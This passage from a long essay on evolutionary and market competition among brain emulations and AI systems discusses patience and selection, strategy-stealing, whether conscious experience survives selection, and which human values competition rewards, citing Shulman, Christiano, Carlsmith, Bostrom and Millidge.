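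In *Market Selection* (2009), Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that, of two traders with identical preferences, the more accurate one must win if total output stays within limits or if γ never rises above some level, however rich the traders become. Otherwise the less accurate trader may survive. As the traders' disagreement grows, they come to value an extra unit of spending very differently. But if γ rises steeply with wealth, a large difference in that value corresponds to only a small difference in how much they spend. In one example, the traders end up with equal shares even though their disagreement keeps growing. Bad forecasts would therefore harm a trader least where people had nearly everything they wanted.

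### Spending last

A clan that cares about choirs need not buy any while it is competing. Suppose it reinvests everything for 500 periods and then spends all its wealth on choirs. After the 500 periods, it is about 152 times as rich as a clan that spent 1 per cent of its wealth each period. Until it starts spending, its accounts look the same as those of a clan that wants only money.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future of humanity, applied this argument to the settlement of space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians need not lose, even though spending on happiness slows expansion, because they can expand at almost full speed until they get to the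 most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then turn their resources to happiness.

Until then, the Eudaimonians need only carry instructions for what to do afterwards. Shulman expected both sides to use self-replicating probes, which would need an artificial intelligence, star charts and extensive technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. The Eudaimonian instructions might add one part in a billion to that data, which is itself a small part of a probe's mass. He estimated that the instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, and random differences such as the distances between stars would matter far more.

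Even such a small handicap would be decisive if the competition went on forever, just as the builders' extra 1 per cent is. Shulman answered that it will end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable. The end also determines when the Eudaimonians should start spending. If wealth could grow forever, a perfectly patient clan would always gain by waiting one more period, so it would never spend its wealth.

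Hanson agreed in the comments that a civilisation with a large part of the original frontier could keep a large part of the resources that the race did not use up, but only if it competed as aggressively as the others and used each place only after the frontier had moved too far ahead for this to affect the race. He wrote that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

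Shulman's answer works better for probes than for emulations. An emulation has the self-control of the person whose brain was scanned, and a clan of emulated music lovers might well plan to wait 500 periods but hire a choir after 50. They could put their savings in a trust that released nothing before a fixed date, but they would have to write its rules for a world they could not foresee. Another commenter on Shulman's post doubted that anyone would send probes to create happiness, since whoever paid for them would get nothing in return.

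### Who is willing to wait?

Someone who wants choirs to exist may lose very little by waiting, unlike someone who wants to hear one this evening, who loses everything. In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, argues that evolution does not favour self-interest, because anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want the resources for. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist will gather resources just as her rival does, or join with others to stop him, rather than start by making people happy while he expands unchecked.

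Christiano argues that if people could build minds that reasoned from distant goals and passed those goals on intact, natural selection would not discriminate between their goals at all. The history of life does not look much like this, and he gives two reasons. First, animals do not work backwards from distant goals. They have drives for such things as food and mating, which led to more offspring in the past, so evolution had to favour the drives themselves. Second, parents cannot pass on their values reliably, because every child forms new ones. Organisations have the same problem. A foundation can expand only by hiring, and its staff's values gradually replace the founder's.

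Emulations would satisfy only part of this condition. Exact copying would remove the problem of inheritance, but every copy would have the original's human drives and difficulty planning for distant goals. Selection among emulations might therefore still favour people who enjoy getting richer over people who want wealth only to pay for something later.

According to Christiano, selection favours patience. Patient investors earn higher returns, and people who care about the future may have more children or use their political influence to shape the next century rather than to win now. If selection is efficient, the people with the most influence over the world in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. Preferences about society over the very long run will replace preferences about one's own life. He thinks these long-term preferences are mostly altruistic, although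 he notes that his evidence comes mainly from academics and intellectuals. He guesses that a future shaped by everyone's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse by his own values than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse.

Becker's model and Blume and Easley's model both support the claim that selection favours patience. The claim that self-regarding preferences will fade is weaker for emulations. A human who wants to hear a great choir has to hear it within her lifetime. An emulation with the same wish could have someone pause her, invest her savings and restart her when growth was over. Her wish is only about her own experience, but she can wait as long as any altruist if she trusts someone to restart her.

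A commenter on Christiano's post said the argument assumes that humans will build minds with stable, far-sighted goals before much more evolution takes place, that they will give those minds altruistic values, and that such minds can compete with, or at least survive alongside, minds that plan badly and change their values. The commenter thought that the far-sighted minds humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive. Christiano answered that a competitor who cannot reason about the future is weak in the long run and could win only by some irreversible step, such as killing everyone else. He put the chance that humans would manage the transition at more than 50 per cent, but not 90.

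### When a rival's strategy cannot be copied

In game theory, a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in some games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. In 2019 Christiano borrowed the name for the assumption that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage in competition, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use and keep their own final goals. The Eudaimonians do this when they travel like Locusts, as do the singers when they save like a clan that loves only money.

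In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed several ways the assumption could fail. One is a rival who values growth for its own sake. Suppose a civilisation could reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning most of the galaxy it is in. Someone who wanted happy people, or only paperclips, would refuse, because little would be left to make them from. A rival who cared only about expansion would burn it. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn some resources too, wherever this left them with more in the end, but to have less reason to as the universe filled up.

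Carlsmith distinguishes competition with a rival who wants expansion itself from an ordinary arms race. In an arms race both sides would rather spend less, so both gain from an enforceable agreement. The same is true of two clans that waste most of the unclaimed hardware they rush to grab. But a rival who wants expansion itself would have no reason to sign. How much this matters depends on whether a slower civilisation could keep what it already had. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that conflict in space would favour defenders, and estimated that leaving such rivals alone would lose about 20 per cent of the value of the future. Carlsmith was wary of how confident people are about this.

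Moral constraints can also prevent a clan from copying a rival's strategy. A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when the singers are not. If scruples reduce the singers' return from 10 per cent a period to 9 per cent, and both clans save the same share, the singers' wealth falls to about 40 per cent of their rival's after 100 periods. The singers can postpone their choirs until the competition is over, but they cannot postpone their scruples, because those restrict how they compete.

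Some people could copy the winning strategy only by doing the harm they want to prevent. A clan that wants many long and happy lives, and regards the end of a short-lived spur as a death, could run spurs now to fund better lives later, and might judge this worthwhile. But it would have to weigh the deaths against the later benefits, while a rival who saw no harm in spurs would not. If the clan limited its use of spurs at all, its values would affect its growth.

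Competition can also favour people who do not care what their descendants value, because keeping values stable uses up wealth. Suppose the singers spend 0.5 per cent of their wealth each period on checking that their descendants still love music, while the builders do not care what their descendants want and spend nothing on checking. If the clans are otherwise alike, the singers' wealth falls to about 61 per cent of the builders' after 100 periods and about 8 per cent after 500. The selection term of the Price equation favours the builders, but change within their own line may meanwhile replace their love of monuments with something else.

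Carlsmith also mentions that good people may have to protect the vulnerable, that some values may be easier to persuade others of, and that careless agents may act faster than those who stop to think. A listener objected that bad values could also prevent their holders from using a winning strategy. Carlsmith agreed that it was a little unfair to pick the rival from every possible set of values, and that people with values like the Locusts' might never appear. His point about moral constraints is harder to dismiss in this way, because the singers' rivals need no unusual goal to have an advantage of one percentage point. They need only be willing to cheat when it is profitable and nobody catches them.

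### Leaving it to owners

If none of these problems arose, people who valued conscious, playful lives could save as much as their rivals and pay for such lives themselves. Bostrom considers this reply to his two scenarios and notes that nobody today sees a special need to tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves, but he gives three reasons to doubt that free markets would be enough.

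The first is that property rights may be weak. Groups that care only about efficiency could become powerful enough to rob the others, through a coup, many small thefts or laws they persuade governments to pass in their favour. The others could steal too, but they would be less productive, so he expects resources to flow mostly to the efficient groups. Even if everyone respected existing property, the more efficient groups would reach unowned resources first. Weak property rights are a serious problem for anyone who plans to spend last, because the longer the singers save, the more there is to steal. The singers would also have to match the defences of rivals who never planned to spend anything on choirs.

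However, Bostrom does not think the less efficient side would necessarily disappear. Music lovers might ally with groups that had no interest in music, and mind-scanning might let all of them prove that they were permanently committed to the alliance. If the alliance won, its music lovers would be safe.

His second reason is that values change. Suppose 1 per cent of the singers permanently lose interest in music each period and take their share of the wealth with them. The singers began with the same wealth as the builders and saved more, so after 100 periods the singers and former singers together are about 2.8 times as rich as the builders. But only about 37 per cent of that wealth still belongs to people who love music, which makes them about as rich as the builders. To prevent this, as many people would have to take up music as gave it up. Bostrom suggests that someone about to alter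 her own mind could first make a copy of herself, with the power to reverse the change if it judged that she had become worse. Keeping one's values this way would use resources, because the copy would have to be run.

The third is that people may leave it to others to pay. Suppose a million clans would each give up to 2 units of wealth to make sure that choral music survived, and that this would cost a million units. If each gave 1, all of them would be better off. But one clan's unit makes almost no difference to whether the music survives, so each has reason to keep its money, and the music may disappear even though every clan wanted it to last. A clan that gave anyway would grow a little more slowly than those that did not, so selection would work against such generosity. A clan that wants to listen to its own choir does not have this problem, because its own spending buys the music it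 wants.

Wanting music to exist makes it easier to wait before spending, but also easier to leave the cost to somebody else. If the singers and the builders saved equally, invested equally well and accepted the same methods, their shares of the world's wealth would stay the same, and nobody could tell from their accounts which clan was saving for choirs. Impatience would show up in those accounts as spending, and scruples as profits the clan had turned down. Selection can therefore act on how long owners will wait and on what they refuse to do, but hardly on what they finally want.

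## Is inner experience visible to selection?

A clan that saved for 500 periods to pay for happy lives would have wasted its money if the minds it then ran felt nothing. Whether competition could leave only such minds depends on whether experience affects behaviour. If the contract lawyer's absorption in a difficult negotiation helps her negotiate, a copy without that feeling would do worse and employers would order fewer such copies, so selection could act on the feeling. If the feeling makes no difference to anything she says or does, a copy without it would write the same contracts at the same cost, and selection could not favour either.

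Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain produces feelings but feelings have no effect on the brain or on anything else. Even if this view is false, competition might not protect experience, because the effects of feelings can be harmful. A lawyer who can feel absorbed can also feel bored, and boredom makes people careless. If her mistakes cost more than her absorption earned, a copy who felt neither would attract more orders.

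### What would consciousness be for?

The biologist T. H. Huxley defended epiphenomenalism in a lecture in Belfast in 1874. He compared consciousness to the sound of a steam whistle, which the engine produces but which does nothing to drive it. He argued partly from the fact that a frog without its head still does things that look purposeful, although it is probably not conscious. Huxley thought the same kind of machinery could explain what people do.

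In *Are We Automata?* (1879), the psychologist William James argued that consciousness seems to have developed gradually among animals and to be greatest in those with the largest brains. He reasoned that organs that develop this way have a use, so consciousness should have one too. A frog that has lost only the upper part of its brain croaks once each time someone pinches it under the arms. A person might respond to the same pinch in countless ways, depending on mood and memory. James thought this flexibility was dangerous, because a brain that the slightest hint can push in any direction is as likely to do something crazy as something sensible. He compared its actions to throws of dice, and suggested that consciousness loads the dice by comparing possible actions and choosing the ones that serve the animal's interests.

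James's suggestion explains why comparing and choosing are useful, but not why comparing has to feel like anything. A chess program compares millions of positions and picks a good move, and few people think it feels anything. If an employer could buy the comparing without the feeling, the suggestion would give him no reason to pay for the feeling.

### Why does burning hurt?

James had a more specific argument, which he used again in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). It starts from the observation that, with some exceptions, what harms us is unpleasant and what helps us is pleasant. Hunger, suffocation, burns and exhaustion are unpleasant, for example, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant.

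If feelings guide behaviour, natural selection can explain why harmful things tend to feel bad. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would keep its head under water and die within minutes, while one that hated it would come up for air. After many generations, the surviving animals would be those whose pleasures and pains steered them away from danger.

If feelings have no effects, natural selection cannot explain why pleasure nearly always accompanies what helps an animal and pain what harms it. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would come up for air just as quickly as one that hated it, because its brain would lift its head whatever it felt. It would leave as many offspring, so selection could not remove it. Burning could just as well be delightful and breathing agonising. This match between feelings and what helps or harms the animal would be an enormous coincidence, so James concluded that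 feelings probably have effects.

If feelings could vary freely while behaviour stayed the same, a line of emulated lawyers who worked in constant agony could spread as fast as a line who enjoyed the work. The lawyers in agony would not complain or ask for higher pay, because the two lines would behave identically.

### By-products

Useless traits do evolve, however, when they come along with useful ones. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that a useless mind could not have evolved by natural selection, and in 1982 Frank Jackson pointed out the mistake. A polar bear's heavy coat is a burden, but selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats are heavy. Feelings might likewise be by-products of brain processes that help animals survive.

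Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that James had considered the possibility that feelings are by-products. James treated the fear of heights, seasickness and the love of music as by-products. He reached this view of the fear of heights because it varies greatly from person to person and does more harm than good. The pains of injury and hunger vary much less, and nearly everyone, in any culture, would rather lose a hair than break a leg. Biologists generally take a complex and precise pattern as evidence that selection shaped a trait, even if they do not yet know what the trait is for. Klein thinks that our most basic pleasures and pains have such a pattern, so selection probably shaped them, which it could not have done if they had no effects.

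But a by-product can be as orderly as the thing that produces it. An animal needs to attend to a broken leg before a torn hair, so its brain has to rank injuries by severity. If each state of alarm in the brain produced a feeling of matching strength, the feelings would show the same ranking without selection having acted on them. This doesn't explain why alarm comes with pain rather than pleasure.

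### Identical, or merely matched?

The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, treats James's argument as a question about probability. If all we know is that pain accompanies brain states that cause an animal to avoid things, pursue them, or do neither, and that the same is true of pleasure, there are nine possible combinations. In ours, pain goes with avoidance and pleasure with pursuit. If all nine are equally likely, epiphenomenalism gives our combination a probability of one in nine.

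William Robinson and Joseph Corabi, whose objections Mørch discusses, point out that James's own view does no better. If feelings have effects but we don't know which feeling has which effect, pain might make animals avoid things, pursue them, or do neither, and so might pleasure, which again makes nine combinations. If pain had made animals pursue things, natural selection would have linked pain to food, and eating would hurt. To predict what we find, James has to add that pain causes avoidance. But an epiphenomenalist can equally add that pain accompanies the brain states that cause avoidance.

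Many philosophers reply that pain is the brain state that makes us avoid things, just as water is H₂O. If so, there is no coincidence to explain, because pain and the brain state are the same thing and could not have failed to match. Corabi answers that even if this identity could not have been otherwise, nobody could have predicted it, and evidence supports a theory only if the theory would have led us to expect that evidence. Robinson adds that we stop wondering why water is H₂O once we know what water is made of, but we would still wonder why a brain state hurts even if we knew everything about it.

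These objections show that James's argument cannot establish that pain is a brain state, but pain may still be one. If it is, selection acts on pain whenever it acts on that state. If a law of nature instead makes the state produce pain, and the pain has no effects of its own, selection acts only on the state and the pain comes with it. Either way, an employer who copies whole brains cannot get the brain state without the pain. The agonised line of lawyers could therefore spread only if their brains differed from those of the contented line, and that difference would probably affect their work.

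Mørch thinks that pain makes us avoid it because of how it feels. She imagines Maya, who has been unable to feel pain since birth and knows almost nothing about it. Doctors cure her, and then she steps on a nail. Mørch argues that this one experience would be enough for Maya to know immediately that anyone who felt it would try to avoid it unless they had some other motive. If feelings have effects because of what they are like, we don't need separate laws for the effects of pain and pleasure, and James's argument works again.

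Some patients with damaged brains say that they feel pain but do not mind it, which seems to refute Mørch. She answers that these patients have lost the part of pain that feels bad and kept only the sensation. A harder problem is that physics seems to explain what brains do without reference to how anything feels. She prefers to solve this with Russellian monism, the theory that physics describes only what matter does, and that experience, or something like it, is what matter is in itself. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* defends James's argument against Popper and Robinson but finds Mørch's version unsatisfactory as it stands.

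A working emulation would provide some evidence here. Its engineers would model only the physical behaviour of cells and connections. If feelings affected the brain from outside physics, the model would leave out those effects, and the emulated lawyer should behave differently from her template. If she behaved the same, her feelings would have to be part of the physical organisation the engineers copied, or lie in the matter itself, as Russellian monists think, or do nothing.

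### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

According to functionalism, a state is pain because of the role it plays. Injury causes it, and it causes wincing, worry, attempts to escape and the belief that something is wrong. Any system with a state in that role is in pain, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is true, a faithful emulation has all the feelings of the person it copies.

The philosopher David Chalmers does not believe that experience can be reduced to anything physical, but in 1995 he argued that it would survive the move to a computer. Suppose surgeons replace the neurons in a woman's brain, one by one, with chips that receive and send the same signals. Because the signals are the same, her behaviour never changes. When no neurons are left, she still says that the rose in front of her is bright red.

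Suppose that by then she experiences nothing. Either her experience vanished all at once, or it faded. If it vanished, replacing a single cell among billions ended her experience, and it is hard to believe in a law of nature like that. If it faded, there was a time when the rose looked pale pink to her and she sincerely insisted that it was bright red. She was attentive and reasoned well, yet she was wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers thought this so implausible that we should conclude her experience never changed. This is called the fading qualia argument, after the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience.

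Joe Carlsmith discussed this reasoning in ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview mostly about whether AI systems could be conscious. He prefers to start with a simpler case, in which you discover that your brain is a computer made of gold, and someone runs the same program on a computer made of silver. You know that you are conscious through some process in your brain, and the silver brain would run the same process, which never checks what it is made of. Or suppose aliens had chosen your metal by tossing a coin. If it had landed the other way, the silver-brained person would also have said that he was conscious, and it would be odd to conclude that you were just lucky.

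Carlsmith is less sure about real brains, because it may be physically impossible to replace neurons one at a time. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the rest of the brain may have come to depend on so many of ATP's properties that no substitute would work. He does not think this shows that only living tissue can be conscious, but it means the thought experiment assumes something about biology that might be false.

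Carlsmith also takes seriously the objection that a simulated brain might only simulate feeling, just as a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. People sometimes answer that a fork is anything that does a fork's job, but nobody can eat with a simulated fork. If a machine used such a simulation to behave exactly like a fork in your hand, it would be much harder to deny that the machine was a fork. The emulated lawyer is more like this machine than like the rainstorm, because her clients can sign the contracts she writes. Carlsmith says that if surgeons replaced someone's whole brain with a computer running a scan of it, and the patient woke up and talked as before, it would be most natural to say that the patient was conscious.

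If Chalmers is right, the laws of nature rule out a version of the lawyer who does everything she does, in the same way, and feels nothing. Selection among faithful emulations could therefore never remove experience, even if experience had no effect on output.

### Doing the same work in a different way

The protection lasts only as long as the mind's functional organisation stays the same. Chalmers's chips copy each cell, so the brain's pattern of activity does not change. But a mind could produce the same contracts through a completely different pattern, as the language model trained on a diary imitates the diarist's style without having the diarist's memories.

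The argument gets weaker as the replaced parts get larger. When surgeons replace one cell, the rest of the woman's brain can still judge how the rose looks, and it would be strange if that judgement were badly wrong. But if they replace half her brain with a single program that sends the other half the signals it would normally receive, they may remove the parts that judged her experience. The program would then produce the report "bright red", and nobody need be mistaken about her own experience, because there may be nobody having one. If one program replaces the whole brain, no original part is left to make the judgement, and the argument no longer applies.

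An employer of emulations would often want to make large replacements. Suppose engineers can build a worker from separate modules that writes contracts as good as the lawyer's and costs 0.90 an hour to run, compared with the lawyer's 0.95. Suppose also that the new worker feels nothing. As before, an hour's work sells for 1.00 and each line spends all its income on running more copies.

The two lines start with equal numbers of workers. In one round the lawyer's line grows by a factor of 1/0.95 (about 1.053) and the modular line by 1/0.90 (about 1.111). If we give experience the value 1 in the lawyer's line and 0 in the modular line, the covariance between experience and the copying rate is about −0.015, and the share of workers who feel anything falls from 50 per cent to about 48.6 per cent. The table continues the calculation and also includes a case in which the modular worker is only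 slightly cheaper than the lawyer.

| Rounds | Share of workers with experience, if the modular worker costs 0.90 | Share if she costs 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 47% |
| 50 | 6% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 500 | practically none | 0.5% |

Nobody in this market dislikes conscious workers or pays less for their contracts. The saving comes entirely from the cheaper architecture, and experience disappears because it depended on the old one. This is the reverse of the hitchhiking case, in which the fast drafter's love of choral music spread along with her skill.

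Experience might not survive selection even if it were useful. Suppose the lawyer's absorption improves her negotiating enough to raise the price of her hour to 1.03. Her employer then makes 0.08 from that hour, but 0.10 from an hour of the modular worker's time. BT's happier workers sold more, but a cheaper system that sold as much without being happy would still have replaced them.

### Where would the experience go?

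Bostrom's outsourcing scenario needs only this mechanism, but he also gives a reason to expect the cheaper architecture to look very different from a brain. Human minds may be the best design only under the limits of human biology, where nobody can copy a faculty or send large amounts of data directly from one brain to another. Without those limits, the best design might be very different from a human mind. Modules that followed a common standard could work with more partners, so there would be pressure to standardise them, and a faculty reshaped to fit the standard would no longer be part of one person's way of thinking.

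An emulation could take this path one purchase at a time, without ever deciding to stop feeling. The first purchases would probably be harmless, since people who use calculators are as conscious as people who do sums in their heads. Once she had also outsourced her judgement about which clients to trust, it would be unclear whose experience was left.

Theories of consciousness differ over which purchases would affect whether an emulation has experiences. According to global workspace theory, which Carlsmith mentions, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts at once. On this theory, an emulation who kept the broadcasting system could buy in many skills and still have experiences. An assembly line of modules that passed each result only to the next module might have none, even if it wrote the same contract.

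For comparison, Bostrom points to companies and states, which are highly complex and contain conscious people, but which most of us assume have no feelings of their own. He fears that the machines inhabiting the society he describes would also lack conscious experience. He does not object to their being machines, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon.

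Bostrom also considers how the fear might be groundless. Mathematics, language and executive modules might work well only when built to match one another. The cheapest arrangement would then be a bundle about as capable as a human mind. Bostrom sees no strong reason to be confident of this. Even if he is wrong to doubt it, the fear would be groundless only if the bundle also resembled a human mind in whatever respect matters for experience, and being equally capable does not guarantee that.

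### Would any capable mind be conscious?

Experience would be safe from selection if every mind good enough to compete had it. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith gives some reasons to think this is possible. If consciousness evolved because it helped our brains solve certain problems, other minds that face similar problems might develop it too. It may also be closely tied to modeling oneself in detail and tracking one's own mental states, which he expects advanced AI systems to do anyway. The lawyer needs something like this to know what she has already promised, how sure she is of a precedent, and when a question is beyond her competence.

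He also imagines aliens who have never heard of human philosophy but use a word, "Blargle", just as we use "consciousness", and who puzzle over it in the same ways. He would conclude that they were conscious without asking what their brains were made of.

He counters by comparing us to people who build a machine with wings and feathers but do not understand flight and can never check whether it flies. The machine probably doesn't fly. If consciousness is as specific as flight, a mind that shares many features with ours may well lack it. Consciousness might also be only one of several solutions to the problems our brains faced, as feathers are only one way to fly, or it might be a by-product with no function. In either case, a mind built differently would have much less reason to be conscious.

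A company is a useful test of the argument from self-modelling. It keeps accounts, audits itself, forecasts its sales and tracks which departments are overstretched, so in some sense it has a detailed model of itself. If Bostrom is right that companies have no feelings of their own, then a self-model is not enough for consciousness, and the model has to be of a particular kind. A collection of modules might track its own work in the way a company does. Someone who thinks that any self-modelling system is conscious would have to say that the company is conscious or explain why its model does not count.

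Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that there is no deep fact about whether something is conscious. Biologists once wondered what extra ingredient made things alive, but now they describe what an organism does. If it reproduces but has no metabolism, they can say so without settling whether it is alive. If consciousness is like that, the modular worker might be conscious in some senses and not in others, and whether experience had disappeared would partly depend on how we used the word "conscious". Carlsmith calls this probably the most comfortable position metaphysically, but he cannot bring himself to believe it, because it seems to him a plain and important fact that he is conscious. He says all the available views seem crazy to him.

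Carlsmith is more definite that when a process selects hard for one thing, other things that used to come with it tend to drop away. He fears this could happen to consciousness, just as an employer would not give holidays to digital minds that could do without them. He expects the winners of an extreme competition to be highly intelligent, since they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, but says they might not be conscious.

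### Can we ask them?

A worker's statements about her experience are part of her behaviour, so selection can act on them whether or not they are true. Suppose some clients want a counsellor who really feels for them, and will pay 1.05 an hour for one who convinces them that she does. An emulated counsellor who does feel for them costs 0.95 an hour and earns her employer 0.10. A modular counsellor who feels nothing but sounds just as warm costs 0.90 and earns him 0.15. The clients' wish for real sympathy increases demand for any counsellor who sounds sympathetic, and the modular one meets that demand more cheaply.

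Selection could also produce workers who feel a great deal and deny it. Employers who disliked hearing that their staff were exhausted would order copies of people who said they never minded. Some of those people would be telling the truth, but others might be stoical or have persuaded themselves that they didn't mind. Carlsmith makes a similar point about mathematics in the ForeCast interview. Selection for intelligence usually makes minds better at mathematics, but if being wrong about one branch brought power, hard enough selection might produce minds that were excellent at everything else and wrong about that branch.

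An emulation's reports about her experience would be much better evidence early on. Carlsmith argues that his own talk about consciousness can be a sign of consciousness only if consciousness causes it. The processes that led the template to say "this hurts" would also lead a faithful emulation to say it, so her report would be about as trustworthy as the template's. After a thousand adjustments and several rounds of competition over who sounded most contented, the words might be the same but could have a different cause. The aliens' talk of Blargle impresses Carlsmith because nobody taught it to them or rewarded them for it. That would not be true of a line of emulations whose contracts depended on what they said about their feelings.

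Bostrom suggests that auditing firms might one day inspect a mind directly to check whether it has a quality it claims. To certify experience in any mind, an auditor would need to know which processes produce it, and philosophers disagree about that. But an auditor could compare a running emulation with the original scan and certify that nobody had rearranged the emulation. Someone who accepts Chalmers's argument would then have good reason to believe that the emulation feels what the person who was scanned would have felt. If clients paid the extra 0.05 only for counsellors with this certificate, the emulated counsellor and an uncertified modular one would each earn 0.10 an hour, and an employer would have no reason to prefer the cheaper mind.

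Most clients who buy contracts would have no reason to pay for a certificate. For such work, Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds of the kind we value. In the example, a tax of 0.05 an hour on the modular worker would cancel her advantage. The tax collector would need to know only which architecture was running, not what each worker felt. But a country that imposed the tax alone would lose business to countries that did not, so Bostrom thinks such a policy could last only if it applied everywhere.

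## Which human values does competition reward?

A value that already brings its holders more business would not need Bostrom's subsidy. If clients return to a lawyer who keeps her promises and avoid one who breaks them, competition produces more copies of the honest lawyer, and promise-keeping spreads with them. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that many of the values people fear losing are of this kind. He was replying to Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* and discussing a future in which a great many AI systems compete. He argued that hard competition cannot always destroy human values, because it produced them.

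### Values that competition produced

Millidge starts with plankton. There are very many kinds, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, so competition doesn't always leave one best type. He gives several reasons. Extra ability usually brings diminishing returns, energy spent on one ability can't be spent on another, and each new species creates openings for others. When a species becomes very common, its rivals also benefit more from specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

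Emulations could also lose their advantage as they become more common. Suppose firms order a million copies of the world's best negotiator. Every firm that negotiates against her then has a reason to study how she bargains, and perhaps to hire a copy of her to practise against. As they learn her methods, her advantage shrinks, and the next order may go to a less gifted negotiator whom nobody has studied.

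Millidge looks at the drives that people share with many other animals. Affection and friendship give an animal allies who help it when it is in trouble. Curiosity and play lead it to try things before it knows whether they are useful. Anger makes it punish cheats, and envy, he suggests, helps stop anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Human cultures then turned these drives into ideas that parents could teach, such as honour, duty and justice. He thinks liberalism also spread because it lets people who disagree work together, and societies that adopted it outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

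One commenter on the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* answers that evolution could have got humans to reproduce and cooperate in several ways. Tool-using animals might have had social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. This is a serious objection if the competitors are AI systems designed from scratch. It matters less for emulations, which would start with the human version of each drive, so the question for them is whether those drives would remain useful.

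### Would the conditions hold among emulations?

Millidge says cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The competitors need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, memories of how others have behaved, and good communication. Cheating must also be possible, and the competitors must be unable to calculate everything.

An emulated worker would have much less power than her employer. If her pay only covers her running cost, she has no savings to run on while she looks for other work, so she cannot afford to leave when he cheats her. Her anger would help her only if other copies shared it, since a hundred thousand copies who all refused to work for a cheat could do him real damage. Millidge notes that someone can be more powerful than any other individual without being more powerful than everyone together, and coalitions matter in that case. But the weak must have something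 to offer a coalition. Another commenter remarks that competition produced kindness among humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

Emulations would gain a lot from trade because they would have different skills and could produce more together than apart. They would also inherit the human habit of wanting many things, whereas Millidge worries that two AI systems that each cared about only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, would find little to exchange. But once the supply of hardware stopped growing, lines of emulations would also be competing for a fixed amount of it, and cooperation could not increase the total.

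Memory matters because people who will meet again have more to lose by cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two emulations earn 3 each if both share what they learn and 1 each if both hoard it, while one who hoards when her partner shares earns 5. Suppose each shares until the other hoards, then never shares again. After every round, there is a chance *d* of another. Someone who always shares expects 3 / (1 − *d*) in total, and someone who hoards from the start expects 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Sharing pays at least as well when *d* is 1/2 or more.

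A spur who ends after an hour has no next round, so *d* is zero for her individually. But her clients will keep dealing with other copies from her line. If one copy pads a bill, the client has reason to suspect a hundred thousand others with the same character, so a line could lose far more by cheating than any human lawyer could. Reputation might therefore reward honesty more strongly among emulations than among people, as long as clients can tell which line a worker belongs to.

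Emulations would communicate at least as well as humans do, except across differences in speed. To an emulated lawyer running a thousand times faster than a human, a one-second pause in a human's reply would feel like nearly 17 minutes. She would find it much easier to befriend emulations who ran at her speed.

Norms of honesty are useful only where somebody might lie. Millidge suggests that AI systems might read one another's minds so well that deception became impossible. They would then cooperate very closely, but would not need many of the values that now limit cheating. He thinks this might be good. Among emulations, inspection by employers could have the same effect if it were reliable enough. An emulated lawyer's conscience would then no longer affect what she did, so it would spread or disappear by drift.

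Limited computation matters because, on Millidge's account, a rule such as "do not steal" condenses a long calculation about what happens to thieves. Suppose a lawyer with a running cost of 0.95 an hour could spend six minutes on each contract working out whether she could safely cheat. Each check would cost 0.095. If one contract in fifty offers a safe chance to gain 3, checking brings in an average of 0.06 per contract, so a lawyer who never considers cheating does better. If the calculation cost a tenth as much, the lawyer who checked every contract would do better. Cheaper hardware alone might not have this effect, because prices would also fall, leaving less to gain from each contract. A separate program that did the calculation much more cheaply than a brain would be a greater threat to the rule.

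Millidge also imagines AI systems that merge instead of trading. In one reply's example, a mind that wants paperclips has 99 per cent of the bargaining power and a mind that wants staples has 1 per cent. They could become a single mind that cares about the two in those proportions, and both might gain. Whole-brain emulations probably could not merge this way, though minds made of separate modules might. According to another reply, humans already merge their goals a little whenever they care how things turn out for friends and colleagues. Copies of one lawyer would start with the same goals and memories, which may be as close to merging as emulations would come.

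### When copies work with copies

When nobody can see anyone else's preferences and partners meet at random, selection leaves people who behave selfishly. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences private but dropped the assumption that partners meet at random. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff to someone who does *x* when her partner does *y*. The person they call homo moralis chooses the action that maximises

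(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*)

The first part is what she would actually earn. The second is what she would earn if her partner acted as she does, so it measures how well an action would turn out if everyone took it. Her degree of morality, *k*, runs from 0, where she is purely selfish, to 1, where she follows Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules she could want everyone to follow.

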